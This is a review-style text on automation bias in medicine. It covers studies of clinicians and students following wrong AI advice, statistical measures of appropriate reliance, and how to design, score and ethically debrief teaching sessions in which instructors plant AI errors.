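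Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, although radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI. Skitka's students similarly underestimated their aid but still followed its wrong directives.

These results favour the objection, but they do not show that the label is irrelevant. Accuracy was slightly higher under the human label in both groups. Among the non-radiologists, the estimated odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.4 times as high with that label, with a plausible range from just under 1 to nearly 2, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the AI label.

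The study also had only one kind of human adviser, an experienced radiologist. Physicians may have deferred about equally to the radiologist as a senior colleague and to the AI as a machine. Or wrong information may do the same damage whatever its source. Either could explain the equal result, so we cannot tell from this study which is right.

Gaube and colleagues found that 41.7% of the non-radiologists and 27.5% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong. Two cases are too few to show that these physicians always defer, since a physician with an even chance of getting each one wrong would miss both a quarter of the time. Some cases were also difficult regardless of the advice, and the study had no group without advice to show how difficult they were.

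The later experiment *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* again varied whether advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, but all of the advice was correct. Unlike the radiologists in the 2021 study, physicians rated the advice labeled as AI higher. They were most accurate when that advice came with marks on the X-ray. Opinions about the source seem to vary between studies, and an experiment with no wrong advice cannot show whether those opinions affect how people handle errors.

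### What wrong information cannot explain

Omission errors are the best reason to think that automation bias is more than a reaction to wrong information. When Lyell and colleagues' software failed to warn about a dangerous medicine, students missed it more often than they did with no software, even though the software had given them no false information about it. In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid also missed far more of the events it didn't announce than students without one. In both experiments, students seem to have watched less closely because they expected the system to alert them.

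One possible reply to the objection is that silence from a system that normally gives warnings is also information, and in these cases it was misleading. That is partly true, but it also means that people relied on the system's silence instead of checking for themselves, which is automation bias. The same could happen with a pharmacist who usually phones about drug interactions and one day does not, so the bias may not be unique to machines.

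The argument for calibrated trust is stronger. In the Pakistani team's earlier trial, physicians who could consult the language model scored almost 29 points higher than those who could not, and the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. Teaching those physicians to distrust every suggestion would have lowered their scores a great deal.

What good judgment requires in a given case depends on whether the learner's first answer was right and whether the advice was right:

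| First answer | Advice | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Very little, because agreeing is easy |
| Right | Wrong | Whether the learner keeps a correct answer under pressure |
| Wrong | Right | Whether the learner accepts help |
| Wrong | Wrong | Whether the learner checks the record or reference, since neither answer is safe |

A session with only wrong AI advice can't test whether learners accept correct advice, so it also needs cases where the advice is correct. Counting how often learners change their answers in each situation is part of scoring.

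### A design that separates the explanations

To separate automation bias from authority bias and plain misinformation, researchers can randomly assign learners to four versions of the same case. In the methotrexate case, one group would get no advice. The other three would read the same wrong recommendation, word for word, attributed to an AI tool, a consultant or a fellow student. The fellow student serves as a source with little authority.

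| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three sources cause about the same number of extra mistakes compared with no advice | Wrong information, whatever its source |
| The AI and the consultant cause more mistakes than the student | Authority bias, with learners treating the AI as an authority |
| The AI causes more mistakes than either person | Something specific to the AI label |

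Automation bias involves reduced checking, so the study should measure checking as well as decisions. In every group, the software should log whether learners open the medication list and the drug reference, and learners should report afterwards what they saw. If learners check less with AI advice than with no advice, the tool has probably replaced some of their checking. If they also check less with the consultant's advice, the habit is not limited to AI.

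If the AI's and the consultant's advice use identical text, students may not believe the label, because consultants do not write like language models. Gaube et al. point out that advice on a screen also leaves out the conversation physicians have with colleagues, whom they usually consult after reviewing the case themselves. Changing only the label therefore isolates the effect of the name but does not capture the whole difference between asking a colleague and using a tool.

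They left out a no-advice group because, they argue, checking someone else's answer is a different task from producing one, so comparing two sources of advice is more direct. Lyell made a related point in The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?*, saying that clinicians with such tools are "supervising a machine" instead of actively doing the task. The argument holds for a study of labels. But if the question is whether introducing the tool causes mistakes, the change of task is part of the tool's effect, and only a comparison with a no-advice group can measure it.

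The size of the class limits which comparisons are worth making. If 20% of students would prescribe the wrong drug alone and 50% would with wrong AI advice, about 40 students in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If 40% made the mistake when the advice was attributed to a consultant and 50% when it was attributed to an AI, each group would need nearly 400 students. A single medical school can therefore test whether wrong advice causes mistakes in its students, but comparing the AI with a consultant will usually take several schools.

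## Scoring what learners do with right and wrong advice

A comparison group shows whether wrong advice caused extra mistakes, but the instructor still has to decide which mistakes to count and what to divide them by, and those choices can make the same behaviour look rare or common. If the software records each learner's first answer, final answer, confidence and pages opened, an instructor can calculate the five measures in the table. The "promoted" answer is the wrong one that the advice recommends.

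| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Commission rate above baseline | Share of learners who give the promoted answer with wrong advice, minus the share who give it with no advice | Which learners the advice changed, and whether they would accept good advice |
| Correct first answers abandoned | Wrong final answers ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | Learners who started with a wrong answer, and how learners handle good advice |
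| Wrong first answers corrected | Right final answers ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | Whether the learner checked the advice or just accepted it |
| Verification score | Necessary sources opened ÷ all necessary sources | Whether the learner took in what the sources showed |
| Confidence gap | Average confidence in right answers, minus average confidence in wrong ones | How often the learner was right |

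The first formula also works for omission errors. The instructor takes the share of learners who missed the problem when the software gave no alert and subtracts the share who missed it when working without the software.

### The commission rate and what students knew beforehand

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but not started their main clinical rotations. According to Solan's news report *Study* (2026), each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination. One group of 37 saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw misleading ones. The misleading explanations were plausible and often drew a false conclusion from accurate premises.

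| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Promoted option, as a share of wrong answers | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Promoted option, as a share of all answers | 20% | 23% | 64% |
| Average confidence on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The third row is the share of answers that were wrong multiplied by the share of those that were the promoted option. The commission rate was 44 percentage points above baseline (64 minus 20), but accuracy fell by only 12 points. The other 32 points came from students who would have been wrong anyway but switched to the promoted option. An instructor who looked only at accuracy would therefore greatly underestimate how strongly the text steered students, while looking only at the commission rate would lead them to overestimate how many right answers were lost.

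Students without explanations answered only 21% of questions correctly and picked the promoted option 20% of the time, which limits what the trial can show. Random guessing would give 20% for both if the questions had five options, a common format for this type of examination, and 25% if they had four. Either way, most of these students probably did not know the answers, so few of the misleading explanations contained errors that students could have caught. Following a plausible text is reasonable when the alternative is a guess. The trial is good evidence that misleading text steers students who lack the knowledge to resist it, but weak evidence about whether students fail to check.

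The result for correct explanations is harder to explain. Students chose the promoted option 64% of the time, so an equally clear text supporting the right option should have raised accuracy far above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations described the condition without pointing to one option as clearly. Teng and colleagues conclude that, for novices, the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit of correct ones. That conclusion may not hold beyond this set of texts, because the medical students in Wuhan moved strongly towards the right drug when the AI recommended it.

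### What a first answer adds

Teng's figures describe groups, so they cannot show which students gave up a right answer. To see that, the instructor needs each learner's answer from before the advice appeared. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures that use these first answers. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice.

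Suppose a student answers 12 cases, eight with sound advice and four with planted errors. Her first answer is right in six of the sound cases and three of the flawed ones. Of the two sound cases she first gets wrong, she takes the advice in one, so her relative AI reliance is 1 out of 2. Of the three flawed cases she first gets right, she keeps her answer in two, so her relative self-reliance is 2 out of 3. The other seven cases count towards neither measure.

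Schemmer and colleagues leave out those seven cases because the learner and the AI were either both right or both wrong at the start. If both were right and the answer never changed, nobody can tell whether the student relied on the tool or on her own judgment. If both were wrong, neither the tool nor the student's own answer was worth relying on. Leaving these cases out makes sense for measuring reliance, but it creates a gap for a safety exercise. A student who first chooses trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the woman on methotrexate, sees the tool agree, and prescribes it has made the mistake the case was designed to expose, and neither measure records it.

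Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. In twenty, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, but only ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Sixteen reported plain accuracy, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Agreement and switching rates are of little use on their own because they rise whether people accept good advice or bad.

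*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same test with 46 dermatology physicians, who were given 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI tool called CORA and could revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of the 171 wrong first answers for which CORA was right (64.3%), and kept 31 of the 48 right first answers for which CORA was wrong (64.6%).

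Physicians abandoned about a third of their right answers when CORA contradicted them with a wrong one, but this barely affected the gain in average accuracy because such contradictions arose in only 48 of 736 decisions. They also gave up six right answers that CORA had agreed with, which neither of Schemmer's measures counts.

Both measures require an answer from the learner before the advice appears, so they do not work for cases that show the advice from the start. For those cases, the instructor has to rely on a comparison group.

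Scoring only a single answer also hides changes in a learner's thinking. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a pilot exercise, second-year medical students ranked their possible diagnoses before and after they used an AI chatbot. A ranked list can show that the right diagnosis slipped from first place to third. The instructor then has to decide how many points each place is worth, and the planted-error trial in Pakistan shows how much a rubric's weights can matter.

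### How the denominator changes the rate

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias in pathology. Twenty-eight experts, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later they repeated the estimates with predictions from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells.

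Experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI. Of these switches, 29 were for the better and 38 for the worse.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 divided by 560. Dividing 38 by the 67 switches instead shows that 57% of the changes of mind were harmful. To calculate how often experts gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong, we would need to divide 38 by the number of assessments in which the expert was right and the AI wrong, which Rosbach and colleagues do not give. If there were 100 such assessments, the rate would be 38%, and if there were 200, it would be 19%.

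For the physicians who used CORA, Chanda and colleagues published enough counts to calculate every denominator. These physicians gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice.

| Denominator | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 736 | 2.3% |
| Decisions with a right first answer | 521 | 3.3% |
| Decisions with wrong advice | 92 | 18.5% |
| Decisions with a right first answer and wrong advice | 48 | 35.4% |

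The top row shows a hospital how often the tool will turn a right decision into a wrong one. That rate depends heavily on the tool's accuracy, so it would roughly double if CORA were wrong twice as often and the physicians behaved the same way. The bottom row shows an instructor what physicians do when a tool contradicts a right answer. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that earlier medical studies found. Studies with less accurate tools and more careful clinicians could produce the same figure, so the match is weak evidence that clinicians behave alike across specialties.

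The pathology result also depends on the threshold. An expert who moves from 24% to 26% counts as having switched, while one who moves from 30% to 60% does not. The experts' estimates were closer to the true value with AI. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones. No group made the second estimates without AI, so some of the switches may have had nothing to do with it.

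Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments under each condition. Their average error in those assessments was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few assessments and such widely scattered errors, that gap could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that experts relied on the AI more when rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), their reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference.

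A similar scale, called the weight of advice, suits training cases in which the answer is a number, such as a dose:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A student who first writes 10 units of insulin, sees the tool recommend 20, and settles on 15 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice. It also doesn't distinguish a move towards a right dose from a move towards a wrong one, so instructors should calculate it separately for sound and flawed advice. When Rosbach and colleagues did something similar, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could partly tell good predictions from bad ones, which a single average would have hidden.

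### Why the session needs sound advice

Suppose two learners each work through 20 cases, ten with wrong recommendations and ten with right ones. Learner A rejects eight of the wrong recommendations and one of the right ones. Learner B rejects nine of the wrong ones and six of the right ones. In a session with only wrong advice, B would score 9 out of 10 and A 8, so B would look more careful. The cases with right advice show that B rejects most of the tool's recommendations, whether they are right or wrong.

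Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separately measures how well learners tell right advice from wrong and how readily they reject advice in general. It assumes that each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the learner. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The learner rejects any recommendation whose suspiciousness exceeds a personal threshold.

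The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and right recommendations arouse, in standard deviations. The formula is:

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. For A, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. For B, it is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0. A learner who rejected right and wrong advice equally often would have a d′ of 0, whether they rejected all of it or none.

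| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sound decisions about the advice | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| d′ | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The threshold in the last row is minus the average of the two z values. Zero means no leaning either way, and a negative number means a readiness to reject advice. B's result suggests that B is less able than A to tell good advice from bad and, separately, rejects advice too readily. More pharmacology might help with the first problem, and practice with a mostly reliable tool might help with the second.

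The best threshold depends on how often the real tool is wrong. If it is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and a learner who rejects right advice ends up with a wrong answer, A would make 89 sound decisions, B would make 45, and someone who accepted everything would make 90. Blind acceptance is still risky, because the ten errors might include a lethal one, while rejecting good advice often only wastes time or leads to a slightly worse drug. So when a tool is reliable, counting sound decisions is a poor way to score learners unless the instructor gives dangerous mistakes more weight.

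Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) treat both over-reliance and under-reliance as signs that people cannot tell right advice from wrong. That describes learner B, but a learner with a high d′ and a badly placed threshold would also over-rely or under-rely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives an example of a group whose threshold seems to have moved. Adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people more willing to follow the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, with no measurable gain in discrimination. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. Greater willingness to follow all advice raises the overall score whenever most of the advice is right.

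A high d′ does not prove that a learner used the advice well, because d′ also rises with knowledge. A student who knows every drug interaction can tell which recommendations to reject without checking. A learner who rejects wrong advice may still choose another unsafe drug, so the instructor should score the final answer too. The formula fails when a learner rejects all or none of the right recommendations, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. Someone who rejects all ten wrong recommendations then has a rate of 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

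### Whether learners checked, and how sure they were

A verification score counts the sources that a learner needed and opened. In the methotrexate case, these are the medication list and the drug reference. The instructor should also give credit for the reference to learners who name the interaction from memory, or they will lose points for already knowing it. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments often introduce ways to make people engage more with AI advice, but barely measure whether people do.

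The CORA study shows that even reading the sources may not protect physicians from wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues required every physician to judge whether each cited source supported the tool's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who judged that no source supported CORA kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A score based on opening the sources would probably have given both groups full marks.

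Causation may run both ways, because a physician who has begun to doubt their own answer may read a source more generously. When CORA was right, the share of physicians who corrected their own mistakes rose from 34.0% to 76.9% when a source seemed supportive, so reading the sources usually helped. But the tool chose the sources it cited, so checking them is not an independent test of its advice. A verification score should give full credit only for evidence from the patient's record or a separate reference, and only if the learner reports what that evidence showed.

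The simplest measure of confidence calibration is the gap in the table at the start of this section. If learners give their confidence as a percentage, the instructor can also subtract their accuracy from their average confidence. A student who averages 80% confidence and gets six out of ten cases right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A well-calibrated learner may still be wrong often, so calibration can supplement accuracy but not replace it.

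In Teng's trial, confidence rose by about half a point on the three-point scale whether the explanations were correct or misleading. Students who read correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of AI that recognizes genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, participants' confidence instead rose by 0.30 after right AI predictions and fell by 0.06 after wrong ones. Visual explanations made both changes larger. The margins of error were large, so the difference between the studies may not be real.

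Learners can also change their confidence without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7%. An instructor who recorded only the answers would have missed much of the AI's influence.

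### Analysing a whole group

The residents' study also shows that a large number of answers can mislead when only a few people gave them. Ten residents produced 2,230 readings and changed the category in 216 of them, 125 times upwards and 91 times downwards. After the researchers allowed for the small number of residents and the fact that they all read the same images, the true share of upward changes plausibly lay between 39.7% and 74.1%, which is compatible with no leaning at all. The 216 changes carried about as much information as 30 independent ones. Treating all 216 as independent would have narrowed the range to about 51% to 64%, and one could then have concluded that the AI made residents more suspicious.

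Answers from one learner resemble each other because a trusting student tends to be trusting in every case. Statisticians estimate the cost with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (answers per learner − 1) × ρ

ρ (rho) is the similarity among one learner's answers, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical behaviour. If 30 students each answer ten cases with wrong advice and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so their 300 answers give about as much information as 107 independent ones.

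Planted errors also differ greatly in how many students they mislead. According to Solan, 82% of the students who read Teng's most persuasive misleading explanations chose the promoted option, against 18% of students without explanations. For the less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. The commission rate was therefore 64 percentage points above baseline for some questions and 19 for others. An instructor who planted a single error could get either result, and adding more students would only make the estimate for that one error more precise.

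The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets each learner and each case have its own starting level. If it is a probit model, which uses the bell curve to convert predictions into probabilities, and it predicts rejection from whether the advice was wrong, the coefficient for wrong advice estimates d′ for a typical learner. Rosbach and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to estimate the AI's influence but allowed only the experts to vary, so their results may apply more safely to other pathologists than to other tissue images. The ranges Chanda and colleagues gave for the two reliance rates also allowed for differences between physicians but not between questions.

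Usually, only a small share of learners' answers count towards a measure. In the CORA study, 48 of 736 decisions were useful. An instructor can estimate this number beforehand. Suppose 40 students each answer 12 cases, four with planted errors, and the pilot without AI suggests that 70% of their first answers will be right.

| Measure | Calculation | Answers that count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers abandoned | 40 students × 4 flawed cases × 70% | 112 |
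| Wrong first answers corrected | 40 students × 8 sound cases × 30% | 96 |

With a ρ of 0.2, the 112 answers give about as much information as 82 independent ones. If students abandoned 35% of their right answers, the true rate for similar students on these cases could plausibly be between about 25% and 45%. This estimate is precise enough to show a class that it has a problem, but too rough to compare two classes unless they differ greatly. It also covers only four errors, so the instructor should report the rate for each error as well as the average.

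## Running the session and debriefing afterwards

A teaching session with planted errors has six steps: a briefing, a first answer without the AI, the AI's advice, a final decision with reasons, disclosure of the error, and a debriefing. The instructor has to keep this order because students can no longer answer independently after seeing the advice, or reliably report what they believed when they followed it after learning which advice was wrong.

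### One session from start to finish

Suppose 30 final-year students work alone on laptops through the teaching mix suggested earlier: four cases with sound advice, one with an unannounced error, then disclosure and six more cases. The session probably takes just under two hours, including a debriefing in the middle and a shorter one at the end.

In the briefing, the instructor explains what the students will do, who will see their answers and what the records are for. She also gives the truthful cover story, that the AI tool is usually right but can be wrong. Some simulation centres also recite the "Basic Assumptions", which, according to *Psychological safety in health professions education* (2025), remind everyone that all participants intend to perform well and learn. The standards of INACSL, the international nursing simulation association, require confidentiality. In this exercise,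 a promise of confidentiality protects students who make mistakes and keeps all students from telling the next group which case contains the error.

For each case, the student reads the patient's story and record, then enters an initial decision and a confidence rating, which are locked before the AI's recommendation appears. She then makes a final decision and types one sentence of evidence for it. If the tool recommends an antibiotic, "the culture shows it will work" and "the patient takes methotrexate" are both quick to type, but only the second shows that she looked beyond the tool's argument. Finally, she answers a question about one page of the record without reopening it. Every case includes this question, because asking it only in case five would reveal the planted error.

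After the fifth case, the instructor reveals which recommendation was wrong, that she wrote it deliberately, what a safe answer would have been, and where in the record the evidence was. She also says that the other four recommendations were sound. Nobody should leave before hearing the right answer, because people can go on repeating an AI's mistake when they no longer have the AI. This matters most for junior students, who may take what they experience in a simulation at face value (Alinier and Oriot, 2022, *Simulation-based education*).

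The debriefing should open with the students' reactions, before any pharmacology. Alinier and Oriot note that learners who feel deceived may say so only indirectly, and tend to do so in this early phase. An instructor who goes straight to drug interactions will probably miss these hints.

### Choosing a format

Instructors can run these steps on paper, on a screen, with a simulated patient or a mannequin, or in an examination. Pico, Evain and colleagues (2026), in *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, argue that the learning goal should determine the format. They cite studies in which learners performed similarly on simulators that differed in realism, and warn that details unrelated to the goal can overload learners.

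| Format | What it tests well | What makes a planted error difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Written case | Whether a student working alone checks the record or a reference | Paper keeps no log of the pages a student opened |
| Web application with a chatbot | How a student questions the tool | A live chatbot may correct the error or add others |
| Simulated patient | Whether a student asks the question that exposes the error | The evidence appears only if the student asks for it |
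| Mannequin | Whether a team overrules a tool under time pressure | One person's decision can hide what the others thought |
| Examination station | Whether an individual meets a standard | Candidates warn each other, and one station holds only one or two errors |

The case of the woman on methotrexate needs only written text and a clickable record, because it tests whether trainees open her medication list. A mannequin would cost more without testing that any better. It would suit a case in which a patient is deteriorating, a tool gives wrong advice about fluids, and a team has a few minutes to decide.

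Very few teachers have published sessions in which they planted AI errors. Most published examples are experiments on written cases. These include *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a Pakistani trial with six vignettes, and an experiment by Teng and colleagues, who wrote misleading explanations for examination questions. *From authoring to editing* proposes planting errors in the notes that AI software drafts after a simulated consultation. Learners would begin with annotated sample notes containing a single type of error, then move on to subtler errors. According to the proposal, no study had measured whether trainees catch errors in AI-drafted notes as of October 2026.

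In the other formats, researchers have let the AI make its own mistakes or have used AI for something else. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is the most detailed example with simulated patients. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients voiced by a language model. The model only answered the doctor's questions and never volunteered a diagnosis. In randomly chosen consultations, a second AI system used the live conversation to display possible diagnoses as it went on.

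The assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same first diagnosis 55.8% of the time. The assistant also ran unseen in the consultations without help, where doctors matched its wrong leading suggestion 38.8% of the time. The 17-point gap might be automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

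The 38.8% figure is useful to anyone planting an error in a spoken consultation. The assistant's only input was what the doctor and patient said, so a question the doctor forgot to ask misled both the doctor and the assistant. An instructor who relies on a live assistant therefore cannot predict when it will be wrong, or tell whether the student or the tool caused a mistake. Scripting the wrong suggestion solves this, and hiding it from half of the students is a good way to get a no-advice comparison.

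Unplanned AI errors can also be good material for a debriefing. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2026), trainees practised handing patients over from the operating room to intensive care while AI software drafted the handover note. Five notes contained 18 errors. In one, the team had said phenylephrine but the software wrote ephedrine, a different drug for raising blood pressure. Trainees said the notes helped them see what they had left out and discuss the limits of AI. The instructor did not have to deceive them, but could not choose which errors they would see.

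No examination stations with a flawed AI adviser seem to have been published yet. In *Voices of Innovation*, a report on psychiatric nursing education in the United Arab Emirates, the AI played the patient. Students prepared for five minutes, spoke with the simulated patient at one station, and answered an examiner's questions about the case at the next. An examiner could adapt the second station by giving students an AI-written treatment plan with one error and asking whether they would carry it out.

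### Students who could not tell good influence from bad

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden et al., 2026) describes the closest thing to an ordinary lesson of this kind. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, 185 second-year medical students used a web application to rank their possible diagnoses for a case, consult a built-in chatbot, and rank the diagnoses again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

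Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26, and did not change for 94, about half. Students who did worst at first improved the most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, which is consistent with automation bias.

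The abstract mentions no planted errors. The chatbot's own mistakes may have misled the 26 students, or the students may have asked it poor questions or misread sound replies. Some may have changed their minds regardless of the chatbot, and no group ranked the diagnoses twice without AI to test for this. The lack of this comparison also weakens the finding about the lowest scorers, because people with a poor first score tend to do better on a second attempt anyway.

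The influence ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because a student who reordered her list after talking to the chatbot has good reason to say it influenced her, whether the new order is better or worse. In a debriefing, asking "How much did the AI influence you?" will identify the students who changed their answers but won't show which of them should have kept their original ones. The instructor can show each student both rankings side by side and ask what evidence justified the change.

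### What learners may know in advance

Simulation educators disagree about misleading learners. In *Trickery or training?*, Brazil (2022) recalls a simulation she took part in as a learner. Her team prepared for one trauma patient, but more arrived, a truck in the accident turned out to have been carrying toxic gas, and staff, some of them secretly working with the instructors, began to collapse. The debriefing covered leadership and awareness of the situation, but she still felt tricked and wondered what else to expect that day.

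Brazil objects to broken equipment and unhelpful actors whose only purpose is to toughen learners up. She accepts that some cases are less clear. She advises educators to weigh the benefits of a deception against the loss of trust, be careful about manipulating emotions, reflect on their intent, and, if possible, tell learners that some deception will occur.

Alinier and Oriot are more permissive. They argue that instructors conceal something in nearly all simulations, and that this is usually ethical if three conditions hold. Learners must have agreed to a "fiction contract", an agreement to treat a realistic but imperfect situation as real. The deception must help them perform better in future without risking their psychological safety. And the debriefing must let them understand and accept the reason for it.

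The two positions differ less over a planted AI error than over staff who pretend to collapse. Wrong advice is a normal feature of clinical AI, so students who are told that the tool can be wrong have agreed to work with that possibility. Hiding which case contains the error is then like hiding the diagnosis. An instructor who says that a real company's product produced the advice, or that the tool is 99% accurate after making it wrong in one case out of five, is making a false statement, which needs a much stronger justification. A teaching session hardly ever has one, since many people follow an AI's mistakes even after a warning, as Vicente and Matute found.

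Under the *Healthcare Simulationist Code of Ethics*, educators must be explicit about the nature and purpose of an activity, including any research, and must keep deception to a minimum. They may not use it to conceal risk or an intent to harm or punish. *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Deception in Simulation* (Calhoun, Pian-Smith and colleagues, 2020) sets out decision points for educators who judge that deception is necessary, and high-risk situations to avoid. There is little evidence on whether deception causes harm. The few trials of deception in simulation are small, and they tested whether trainees would challenge a senior doctor, which is probably more upsetting than being misled by software.

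Consent is simpler in research than in teaching. The doctors in the Spanish study gave written consent after reading about the tool, the simulated cases, the time required, the random assignment and the assessment of their diagnostic accuracy. Cusacovich and colleagues also measured over-reliance, but they don't list it among the things participants read about. Mentioning it might have put the doctors on guard. Researchers who leave it out can explain it afterwards and let participants withdraw their data.

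Students in a compulsory class cannot easily refuse to take part, so the instructor should keep the session's results out of their grades. If she also wants to use the data for research, someone who does not grade the students should ask their permission separately.

### Preventing shame and lasting distrust

A student who has just prescribed a potentially fatal drug combination may feel ashamed, even though the patient is fictional. The background review in *Turning nursing students’ mistakes into resources for learning in simulation-based training* (2025) reports that a safe setting, experienced facilitators and open discussion eased students' bad feelings about errors in simulation. According to *How facilitators use healthcare students’ mistakes to promote reflections and discussions* (2026), feedback should address the situation, not the student's personal worth. Facilitators find this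 hard because they worry that criticism will damage the relationship or make students defensive.

Planted errors make the debriefing easier in one respect, because the instructor wrote the wrong advice and can say so. Saying "I left out the one fact that mattered, and 14 of you followed the advice" focuses the discussion on how the advice misled students, and from the anonymous count each of the 14 can see that others made the same mistake. The instructor should not take all the blame, though, because a real tool could leave out the same fact, and the students could have opened the medication list with one click.

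The instructor should also ask a student who caught the error to explain how, and point out good checking by students who missed it. Alinier and Oriot recommend highlighting what learners did well, so that they do not think their teachers are only looking for faults. They also warn that a very hard first scenario can provoke strong reactions from people new to simulation, which is another reason to open with cases where the AI advice is sound. Rudolph and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Establishing a safe container for learning in simulation* that psychological safety may not completely remove the feeling of risk in front of other people.

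Students can also come away distrusting the instructor, and Brazil warns that trust between teachers and learners is hard to regain. The instructor can protect it by disclosing every planted error on the same day and by saying, before the remaining six cases, that some of the AI advice in them is also wrong. A second surprise would teach students little new and would give them reason to suspect everything she says in the next class.

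### SEED and DEFT-AI

Two recent frameworks give instructors a structure for the conversation. Samita Heslin, of the emergency medicine department at Stony Brook University, designed SEED for moments when an AI recommendation conflicts with a trainee's judgment. In an invented example from Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, a student wants to send home a 52-year-old woman whose chest pain looks harmless, while the AI tool grades her as intermediate risk and recommends admission. The supervisor takes the student through four stages:

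1. Surface: the student explains her reasoning and says where the AI's recommendation differs.
2. Explore: they look at which facts each side weighed most heavily, what information the AI uses and what it may be missing.
3. Evaluate: they consider the context that the AI lacks, the student's confidence, and the consequences of following either recommendation.
4. Decide: the student chooses, says how she would document and justify a disagreement with the AI, and explains the decision as she would to the patient.

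Nobody has tested SEED. Heslin derives it from theories of reasoning, trust and learning, illustrates it with hypothetical cases, and leaves its feasibility and educational effect to future studies.

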